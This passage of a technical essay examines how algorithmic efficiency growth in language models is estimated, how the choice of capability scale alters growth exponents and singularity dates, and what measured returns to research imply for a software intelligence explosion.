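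The cut would be 30% with Hoffmann's original exponents and 34% with the refit, instead of a third. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a much shallower slope in their own small models. Loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.093), so a tenfold increase in compute would remove only 19% of it. They used different text and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The slope therefore depends on the experimental set-up, and a slope from one set-up can't simply be applied to a loss series from another.

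Suppose data run out in this example, so the dataset stays at 1.37 trillion tokens and all the new compute goes into a larger model. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 0.043 instead of 0.052. The data term stays at 0.078, so even unlimited compute could remove only the other half of the reducible loss. If data can grow too, 51 times the compute is enough to remove half.

Developers often deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people may prefer a smaller one, trained on far more tokens, because it is cheaper to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. An analyst who looks only at loss and compute would wrongly attribute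 the higher loss to worse algorithms.

### Backing efficiency out of loss, size and date

The simplest way to measure efficiency growth is to compare two models that reach the same loss. If a 2020 model needed 10^22 FLOP and a 2022 model needed 10^21, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or 1.15 log points a year. Few models can be matched this closely, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a regression in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's publication date, parameter count, training tokens and loss on one of three standard test texts.

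The regression adds time to Hoffmann's formula. It treats a newer model as if it had more parameters (N) and more data (D) than it really has, multiplying each by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of A is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

Small changes in loss imply large changes in efficiency. Suppose that, at a fixed model size and dataset size, both reducible terms of the loss fall by 16% a year, or 0.174 log points. With exponents of 0.35, matching that fall by scale alone would require parameters and data each to grow by 0.174/0.35, or 0.50 log points, a year. Together, these equal efficiency growth of 1.0 log point a year, or 2.7-fold. With exponents of 0.25, the same fall in loss implies 4.0-fold growth a year.

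Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. They compared about 90 versions of the regression by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

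The hardest problem is that newer models generally used more compute, so a regression can attribute much of the fall in loss to either compute or publication date. The data include few old models trained with a lot of compute, or new models trained with very little, that would help separate the two effects. The regression also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that they did not, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

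Whether efficiency growth has sped up also matters for a growth exponent. Ho and colleagues tried splitting the record at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that their method had too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one.

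### Later estimates, up to tenfold a year

Epoch AI lists later estimates, most of which replace loss with benchmark scores. These scores also reflect some of the gains from training after the main run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found about threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. A 2025 study by Ho and others found sixfold by its main method and 20-fold by ordinary regression. Ho's best guess in 2026, covering all stages of training, was around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The guess is based on several weak studies, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next.

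Some of the individual comparisons imply implausible growth rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* therefore relies on the median across many levels of capability. Epoch AI lists that median as 16-fold a year, well below the 60 in the title.

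A newer figure based on loss is much closer to the 2024 result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They credit algorithmic progress, though faster hardware could also have shortened training time. The 2.5-fold figure is lower than the tenfold guess partly because loss-based figures cover only pretraining, the main training run on text, while the guess also includes everything developers do to a model afterwards.

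### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

All of these rates are based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement reduces compute by the same fraction at every model size. If a new method halves the compute needed for a small model, it should also halve the compute needed for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in two sets of experiments.

In the first, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the changes cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

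In the second, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly loss fell with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Replacing a modern transformer's components with older ones barely changed the slope.

The team then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and moving from Kaplan's mix of parameters and data to Hoffmann's contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years might be only about 20-fold.

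A short derivation shows how this mixes compute growth with better algorithms. Let loss above the floor fall as C^(−c₁) for the old method and as C^(−c₂) for the new one. If the new method matches the old one's result at compute C while using only C/f, then

f ∝ C^(1 − c₁/c₂).

When the slopes are equal, f is constant. When the new method has the steeper slope, f rises as long as compute budgets do, even if nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train the same kind of transformer with increasing amounts of compute. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Its efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against a standard transformer, its advantage stays at a factor of two, so efficiency doesn't grow. With compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, 63% annual efficiency growth means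 f rises roughly as C^0.35.

An analyst who adds the growth of compute to the growth of A may therefore count some of the compute twice. The mistake is worst in arguments about AI improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, because the part of A that came from larger budgets would stop growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares estimates of A's growth from 2012 to 2023. Counting only the gains that did not depend on scale, about 2.6-fold, gives 0.09 log points a year, while the regression by Ho's team gives 0.99. Tadepalli averages these with two other rates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running models, to get 0.92. In that paper's model, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress alone can sustain an acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined.

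The finding about scale is plausible but depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. Over that distance, a gain proportional to C^0.35 grows about 60-fold, while one proportional to C^0.25 grows only 19-fold. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The two large transitions still account for most of the gain when the team changes the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, so the ranking of the causes is much more secure than the size of the total gain.

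Scale doesn't explain all of the improvement in models, either. Ho points out that models improved in the year before the 2026 article even though training compute didn't grow much, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Better data or better algorithms

Hoffmann's formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. If a developer replaces carelessly written web pages with clear explanations and the model learns faster, the regression by Ho's team counts this as an improvement in efficiency. The regression can't separate the effect of better text from that of a better training method.

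Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data account for most of the progress credited to algorithms. In Millidge's experience, few recent changes to algorithms had a massive effect, and even the main one, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, depended on having the right problems. OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on data, which Epoch AI puts at billions of dollars, also supports this view.

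The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found significant gains from better data in small models, but suggests that large models may gain less because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments, but cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

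### Tokens per run and the stock of human text

Around 2021, most of the largest models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion in 2022, Meta's Llama 3 about 15 trillion in 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3 about 36 trillion in 2025. GPT-3 used 300 billion in 2020, so the token count rose 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3 in about five years, or 2.6-fold a year.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers keep the balanced mix of parameters and tokens, tokens need to grow only by the square root of five, or 2.2-fold. Datasets grew faster than that partly because they started too small. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, so developers first had to raise the ratio to 20, and many then went past it to get models that cost less to run. The growth rate of the data series therefore reflects the rising ratio of tokens to parameters as well as a growing supply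 of text.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. If training datasets grow 2.2-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens in the spring of 2025, a single training run would need the whole stock by late 2027. That date would be mid-2026 at the low end of the range and 2029 at the high end. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise expect that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

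Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* agrees that training data can't keep growing exponentially, but argues that this wouldn't stop software progress, because such progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether software progress would continue at past rates without growing datasets. If much of the measured gain came from collecting and buying better text, it may not continue once the good text runs out.

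Using a regression, Ho's team attributed most efficiency gains to better use of data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite this as an argument that data will not become a bottleneck. Ho puts little weight on the result because the intervals were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it, making better use of parameters the main source of gains.

### Counting synthetic data

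Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. A dataset series has to convert it into some common unit:

D_effective = D_human + ρ × D_synthetic

The replacement coefficient, ρ, is the number of human-text tokens that one synthetic token can replace. Suppose a developer has 20 trillion human tokens in each of two years, while its synthetic tokens double from 10 trillion to 20 trillion. The effective dataset grows by 33% if ρ = 1, but by only 9% if ρ = 0.2. The coefficient probably differs by subject and may fall as synthetic text accumulates, so using a single fixed value is a simplification. In principle, ρ can also exceed 1 if the synthetic text targets exactly what the model needs to learn.

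Synthetic data can also distort the compute series. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This is a 30-fold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's compute is counted, but DistilBERT depended on BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Epoch AI warns that analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so their estimates of efficiency growth include savings that depended on training the larger one.

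In mathematics and coding, a growing share of the data comes from models' own attempts at problems. According to Chan and colleagues, a model tries a problem, a program checks the answer and the model learns from the result. The supply of this data depends on the compute for making attempts and on the number of good problems with reliable checks, neither of which is included in a count of human text. Data could grow much more slowly in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

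### Why loss now says less

For years loss was a good guide to progress, because most of the compute went into training models to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks, and can make it better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary web pages. Inference-time compute, which lets a model work longer before it answers, can raise its score while its parameters, and so its loss, stay the same.

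A series based on loss leaves out large gains made after pretraining. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to think before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics tests. Other estimates put the gains from individual techniques applied after pretraining at 5-fold to 30-fold. If developers moved their best researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the loss series would show a slowdown even if their models were improving faster than before.

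Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each developer has its own text and tokenizer, and loss per token changes with both. Ho's team got around this by using the same public test texts for all models.

The inputs have also become harder to observe. Analysts can calculate a pretraining run's compute from its parameters and tokens, but companies have commercial reasons to keep both secret. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. Without those figures, analysts have to guess compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because compute then depends on how many attempts the model made and how long they were. Cunningham and colleagues write that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain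 largely unpublished, and there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

Developers who release their models openly tend to publish sizes and token counts, while the companies with the strongest models often do not, so the models that remain in the record are not a random sample. Scher's comparison leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, which Scher expects to understate the rate of progress. A series that followed the strongest models until 2024 and mostly open ones afterwards could show a slowdown when the sample changed.

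## How the capability scale changes the exponent

Even a complete and accurate loss series would not determine the growth exponent, because the analyst must still convert losses into a measure of capability, and can do so in many ways. Suppose the excess loss, the part above the floor, halves every year. If capability is the inverse of the excess loss, it doubles every year, so p = 1. If capability is the negative logarithm of the excess loss, it rises by 0.69 every year, so p = 0. Both scales rank all models in the same order, and nothing in the loss series favors one over the other.

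### Powers and exponentials

Suppose capability follows dI/dt = k I^p on one scale, and a second analyst uses J = I^m, with m positive. Then

dJ/dt = m I^(m − 1) × k I^p = m k I^(m + p − 1).

Since I = J^(1/m), the exponent on the new scale is (m + p − 1)/m, which is the same as

p_J = 1 + (p − 1)/m.

An exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1 if the second analyst squares the scale and 1.4 if they take its square root. Such a change moves the exponent closer to 1 or further from it, but the two analysts still agree on whether it is above 1. They also agree on the date of any singularity. If J = I^m, J's growth rate is m times I's and its exponent is 1/m times as far from 1, so the product in T = 1/((p − 1)g) stays the same.

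An exponential change of scale does more damage. If J = e^I, then

dJ/dt = e^I × dI/dt = k J (log J)^p.

With p = 0, capability grows linearly on the old scale. On the new scale its speed is kJ, so it grows exponentially and the exponent changes from 0 to 1. With p = 1, the speed on the new scale is proportional to J log J, which produces a double exponential. In general, the slope of log speed on log level is 1 + p/I on the new scale, which is above 1 for every positive p. At p = 1/2, the first analyst sees a falling percentage growth rate and the second sees a rising one.

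### Moving the zero point

Multiplying capability by a constant leaves p alone, because it only adds a constant to both logarithms. Adding a constant to capability does change p. If J = I + b, the speed is the same on both scales, but a one percent rise in J is a rise of (I + b)/I percent in I. The slope becomes

p_J = p (1 + b/I).

Adding 10 to every value of an exponential series, which has p = 1, changes the measured exponent. It is 11 when the original value is 1, 2 when the original value is 10, and 1.1 when the original value is 100. Subtracting 5 instead gives an exponent of 0.5 when the original value is 10.

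These readings can falsely indicate a coming singularity. If the original series grows by 1 log point a year, then when the shifted series' exponent is measured as 2, that series is at 20 and rising by 10 a year. Its growth rate is 0.5, so the formula for T predicts a singularity in two years, even though the series is just an exponential plus a constant.

### Testing Proposition 1

Jafari and colleagues build their capability scale from losses on a fixed set of benchmarks. They divide each loss by its floor, take the logarithm, average the results with chosen weights, and reverse the sign. They then shift the scale so that capability is zero at a reference date. In Proposition 1, they state that conclusions about singularities do not change under any positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. They also state that p does not depend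 on the benchmark weights or on "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses".

The statement about singularities is correct, since adding 10 to a series cannot make it reach infinity or prevent it from doing so. The statement about p is false, because adding 10 is an affine transformation and it doubled the exponent in the example above. p also depends on the weights. If the score on one benchmark grows exponentially and the score on another grows linearly, p is close to 1 when nearly all the weight is on the first (once the score is well above zero) and close to 0 when nearly all of it is on the second. Squaring every loss and floor is a harmless rescaling because it only doubles the capability scale. But if each loss L is replaced with e^(−1/L), which also preserves the order of the losses, a loss that halves every year gives capability that grows as an exponential minus a constant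 instead of linearly.

The error seems to come from treating a convention as a measurement. Fixing the zero and the unit gives everyone who follows that convention the same p, but a different convention could give a different p.

Setting capability to zero at a reference date makes its logarithm undefined on that date and on all earlier dates, when capability is negative. It also gives any smooth series with a positive speed an exponent near 0 just after the reference date. If capability grows as e^t − 1, with t in years since the reference date, the measured exponent is 1 − e^(−t), which is 0.63 after one year and 0.95 after three. Two analysts who chose reference dates two years apart would therefore measure different exponents for the same progress on the same day.

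The scale has a ceiling as well. The floors cancel when Jafari and colleagues subtract the value at the reference date, which leaves a weighted average of log(L_ref/L), where L_ref is the loss at that date. No loss can fall below its floor, so capability can't exceed the same average with the floor in place of L. With Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 as the reference and the refitted floor of 1.82, a perfect predictor of text would score only 0.08. Capability can never reach infinity on such a scale, whatever slope an analyst measures on the way up. (Jafari and colleagues also count it as a singularity if the speed becomes infinite at a finite level, which a ceiling does not exclude.)

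Their practical advice is better than the proposition. They recommend estimating p on two separate families of benchmarks and investigating any disagreement, which is sensible because the choice of benchmarks can change the estimate.

### The date of a singularity

Let J = h(I) be any smooth, increasing rescaling that is finite whenever I is finite and goes to infinity when I does. The time J needs to reach infinity is

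∫ dJ/(dJ/dt) = ∫ h′(I) dI/(h′(I) dI/dt) = ∫ dI/(dI/dt),

which is the time I needs. Whether a singularity occurs, and when, is therefore the same on both scales. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and argues that it makes no difference which of them one uses to test for a singularity.

A slope measured over only part of the path to infinity can be above 1 on one capability scale and below 1 on another. Suppose p = 1.5 on the scale I, and a second analyst uses J = log I. The slope on the second scale is J/2, which is 0.5 when I is about 2.7 and exceeds 1 only once I passes about 7.4. Both scales still reach infinity on the same date.

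Even whether there is a singularity can depend on the choice of scale, when one scale is bounded and the other is not. In Ord's example, a machine's percentage of correct answers reaches 100 on some date, and its mean time between failures goes to infinity on the same date. Physicists call a singularity that disappears in other coordinates a coordinate singularity. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of the coordinates.

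### The scales in use

The choice of scale can make the same progress in chess look linear or exponential. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two strengths is the odds that one player beats the other. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Strength has a natural zero, which represents a player who never wins, but Elo does not. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when the contrast may come only from the scale.

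The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D, gets an expected score of

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The slope s is a property of the benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

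The fit does not determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The 2025 paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now shifts and rescales the scores so that these two models score 130 and 150.

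Epoch AI warns that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. It intends only that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains, and even this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Percentage changes in ECI, and exponents calculated from them, are therefore meaningless.

Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of ECI instead. ECI's arbitrary zero then does not affect p, because adding a constant to ECI only multiplies its exponential by a constant. Stretching ECI raises its exponential to a power, which changes the size of p but not whether it is above or below 1. On this scale, p is above 1 exactly when ECI itself is speeding up. The size of p means little, though, because ECI's unit is still arbitrary. Taken literally, the exponential makes GPT-5 about 485 million times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

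METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon has a natural zero and a familiar unit. Ho and colleagues found that it rose roughly as e^(3.69C), with C on their original scale, and that this relation accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm. The time horizon is therefore close to an exponential of ECI with a different unit. Ord thinks the time horizon is probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative work.

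Algorithmic efficiency also has a natural zero, and its unit cancels out of every elasticity. Using it avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. But Ord points out that a model of growing efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. To connect efficiency with capability, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families, each trained with one recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 on average for each log point of training compute. If better algorithms alone had produced the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, efficiency would have risen 148-fold.

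The table applies these conversions to an invented record, which gives the speed of ECI in points a year at levels of 130 and 150. The exponent is the slope between the two readings.

| Scale | Rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Exponent if ECI's speed is constant | Exponent if it rises 10% | Exponent if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 1.15-fold | 0 | 0.67 | 4.8 |
| Original capability score | 1.46-fold | 0 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
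| METR's time horizon | 22-fold | 1 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, at fixed compute | 148-fold | 1 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Exponential of ECI | 485 million-fold | 1 | 1.005 | 1.03 |

If the speed rises by 10%, the exponent is below 1 on the first two scales and above 1 on the other three. If the speed doubles, all five exponents are above 1, ranging from 1.03 to 4.8. An exponent therefore can't be interpreted unless the analyst also states which scale was used and where its zero is.

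### Going round the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. They point out that the normalisation of capability cancels because capability is only an intermediate step in this loop.

Suppose a one percent rise in the old capability measure is an m percent rise in a new one. By the chain rule, the response of capability to efficiency is then m times as large and the response of research effort to capability is 1/m times as large, so their product is unchanged. This holds even if the new measure has a different zero, because m can vary with the level of capability.

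Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the exponential of ECI by about 6.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% rise in that exponential adds 0.1% to research effort. The product of these two elasticities is 0.65. If capability is measured by ECI itself, at a level of 150, the elasticities are 0.043 and 15, and their product is still 0.65.

The cancellation works only if both elasticities use the same capability measure at the same level and the new measure is a rescaling of the old one. A different mix of benchmarks is usually not a rescaling, because it can change the order of the models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images. An index with more coding tests would move those models up relative to others, and it might also track usefulness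 in AI research more closely. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capability that helps research from broader capability, and only the narrow kind belongs in the product.

The cancellation also applies only to quantities inside the loop. The resulting exponent is for algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency must be measured from its natural zero. A claim that capability itself is accelerating needs an extra term for how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues put this term near zero, because capability has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But they measured that capability with ECI, so the response is constant, and the term near zero, only for the exponential of ECI. For ECI itself, the term is about −0.04 at a level of 150. If the exponent for efficiency were 1.02, the percentage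 growth rate would be rising for the exponential of ECI but falling for ECI itself.

The cancellation also does not correct a bad estimate of either elasticity. The figure of 6.5 comes from a regression across models, which, like the regressions on loss, may count some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. The within-family average of 0.168 converts to only about 4 ECI points per log point of compute, and the three families range from about 3 to 5.

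Using a compute elasticity in place of an efficiency elasticity also assumes that the two are equal, which is false if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. When efficiency is larger than compute, capability equals compute squared, and further efficiency gains add nothing. A scaling study would then measure an elasticity of 2 even though the feedback loop had stopped working.

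## Returns to research from growth rates

Algorithmic efficiency, A, avoids most of the problems with capability scales. Economists use it to estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI systems took over the research, r would determine whether each gain in efficiency allowed enough further research to keep growth from slowing.

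### The Jones law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1 − β)

The left side is the new efficiency gained per year, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more research at one time speeds discovery. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

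g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, a fixed group of researchers achieves only half its original growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. To keep efficiency growing at a steady rate, research effort has to grow too. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of effort. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

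Two growth rates are therefore enough to estimate r, without separate values for λ and β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations.

The main danger is that efficiency responds to a change in effort with a delay. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so the true r is 1.2, and effort growth doubles from a long-standing 0.43 log points a year to 0.86. Efficiency growth then rises from 0.52 towards 1.03, but it averages only 0.70 over the first three years. Dividing 0.70 by 0.86 gives an estimate of 0.81, which is below 1 even though the true r is above 1. The delay is longer when λ is small, and Erdil and colleagues likewise find that the ratio can be misleading in that case. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so ratios based on the years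 just after it may be too low.

### From r to the growth exponent

Humans did nearly all of the research in the historical record. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = cA, with c a constant. The Jones law becomes

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

and the growth exponent for efficiency is p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1.

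The distance from the threshold is p − 1 = β(r − 1), so the date of a singularity depends on β as well as r, and short records are not enough to estimate β precisely. An r of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which makes p = 1.1, or from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, which makes p = 1.05. If efficiency currently grows by 1 log point a year, the singularity is 10 years away in the first case and 20 in the second.

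The step R = cA also depends on which efficiency A measures. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that it holds exactly if A is the efficiency of running AI. Most of the data are about the efficiency of training it. Better training can also make each AI researcher more capable, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. If AI's contribution to research rises as A^q, the threshold for r is 1/q instead of 1. With q = 2, r would only need to exceed 0.5.

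### Building a measure of research effort

A laboratory's research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and inference compute, which here means the compute that runs AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_staff g_staff + S_exp g_exp + S_inf g_inf

Strictly, the weights should be elasticities, meaning the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent increase in each input. Spending shares can stand in for them if the laboratory divides its money well between inputs. In that case, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of effort, because otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving money from one to the other. Suppose it spends $2 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on staff. One percent more compute costs $20 million and one percent more staff costs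 $10 million, so the extra compute adds twice as much effort. If one percent more of both raises effort by one percent, the elasticities are two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff, the same as the spending shares.

This argument assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. When chips are scarce, additional compute may be worth more than it costs, in which case compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when a laboratory has not found the best mix, its spending still shows how much it believes each input is worth.

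Ho and Whitfill applied the method to OpenAI from late 2022. Compute spending grew by about 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. They put compute's share of research spending at 0.67, the middle of a range from 0.59 to 0.75. The low end comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Effort therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. With efficiency growing at 1.1, r is 0.96. Varying the compute share from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93, but leaving compute out raises it to 1.29.

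Subtracting growth in input prices from growth in total research spending would give the same g_R. But the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't, so no existing price index fits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on what labs spend on inference for research.

### Estimates from chips, chess and published papers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 0.07 log points a year and chip density by 0.35, and dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Ideas got much harder to find, yet r was far above 1. No explosion followed, because denser chips did not do the research.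 For the productivity of the whole US economy, Bloom's team found an r of only about 0.32.

Computer chess provides the best software data. Erdil and colleagues used the record of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate the gain in Elo rating from each update, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so an r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

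The same team studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. For each they had only an average growth rate of efficiency, so they had to update a vague prior on a single data point. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so, and Epoch AI gives more weight to chess. Erdil and colleagues also note that often no measure of effort explains the record of efficiency significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

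Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using published papers as the measure of effort. They got 1.26 for computer vision, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The language-model interval lies wholly above 1, but the estimate depends heavily on how effort is measured. With OpenAI's staff and compute in place of papers, the same article's estimate for language models is 0.96, about half as large. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. OpenAI's budget leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. The fits also gave values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, and hope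 that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

### A chain of adjustments that ends at 1.2

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also started from computer vision, but adjusted the result for a future in which AI does all the research. Efficiency in vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because better training methods also make AI more capable, and then to 4 to include techniques applied after the main training run. Finally, they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.

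Davidson and Houlden next cut the estimate to 1.7 to remove gains that came from designing algorithms for ever larger hardware. They based the size of this cut on the ratio of two estimates of the doubling time of efficiency in image recognition, 9 months and 16 months. The 16-month estimate comes from a method that holds performance fixed. Finally, they subtracted 0.5, leaving 1.2, because they expect returns to fall as software approaches its limits.

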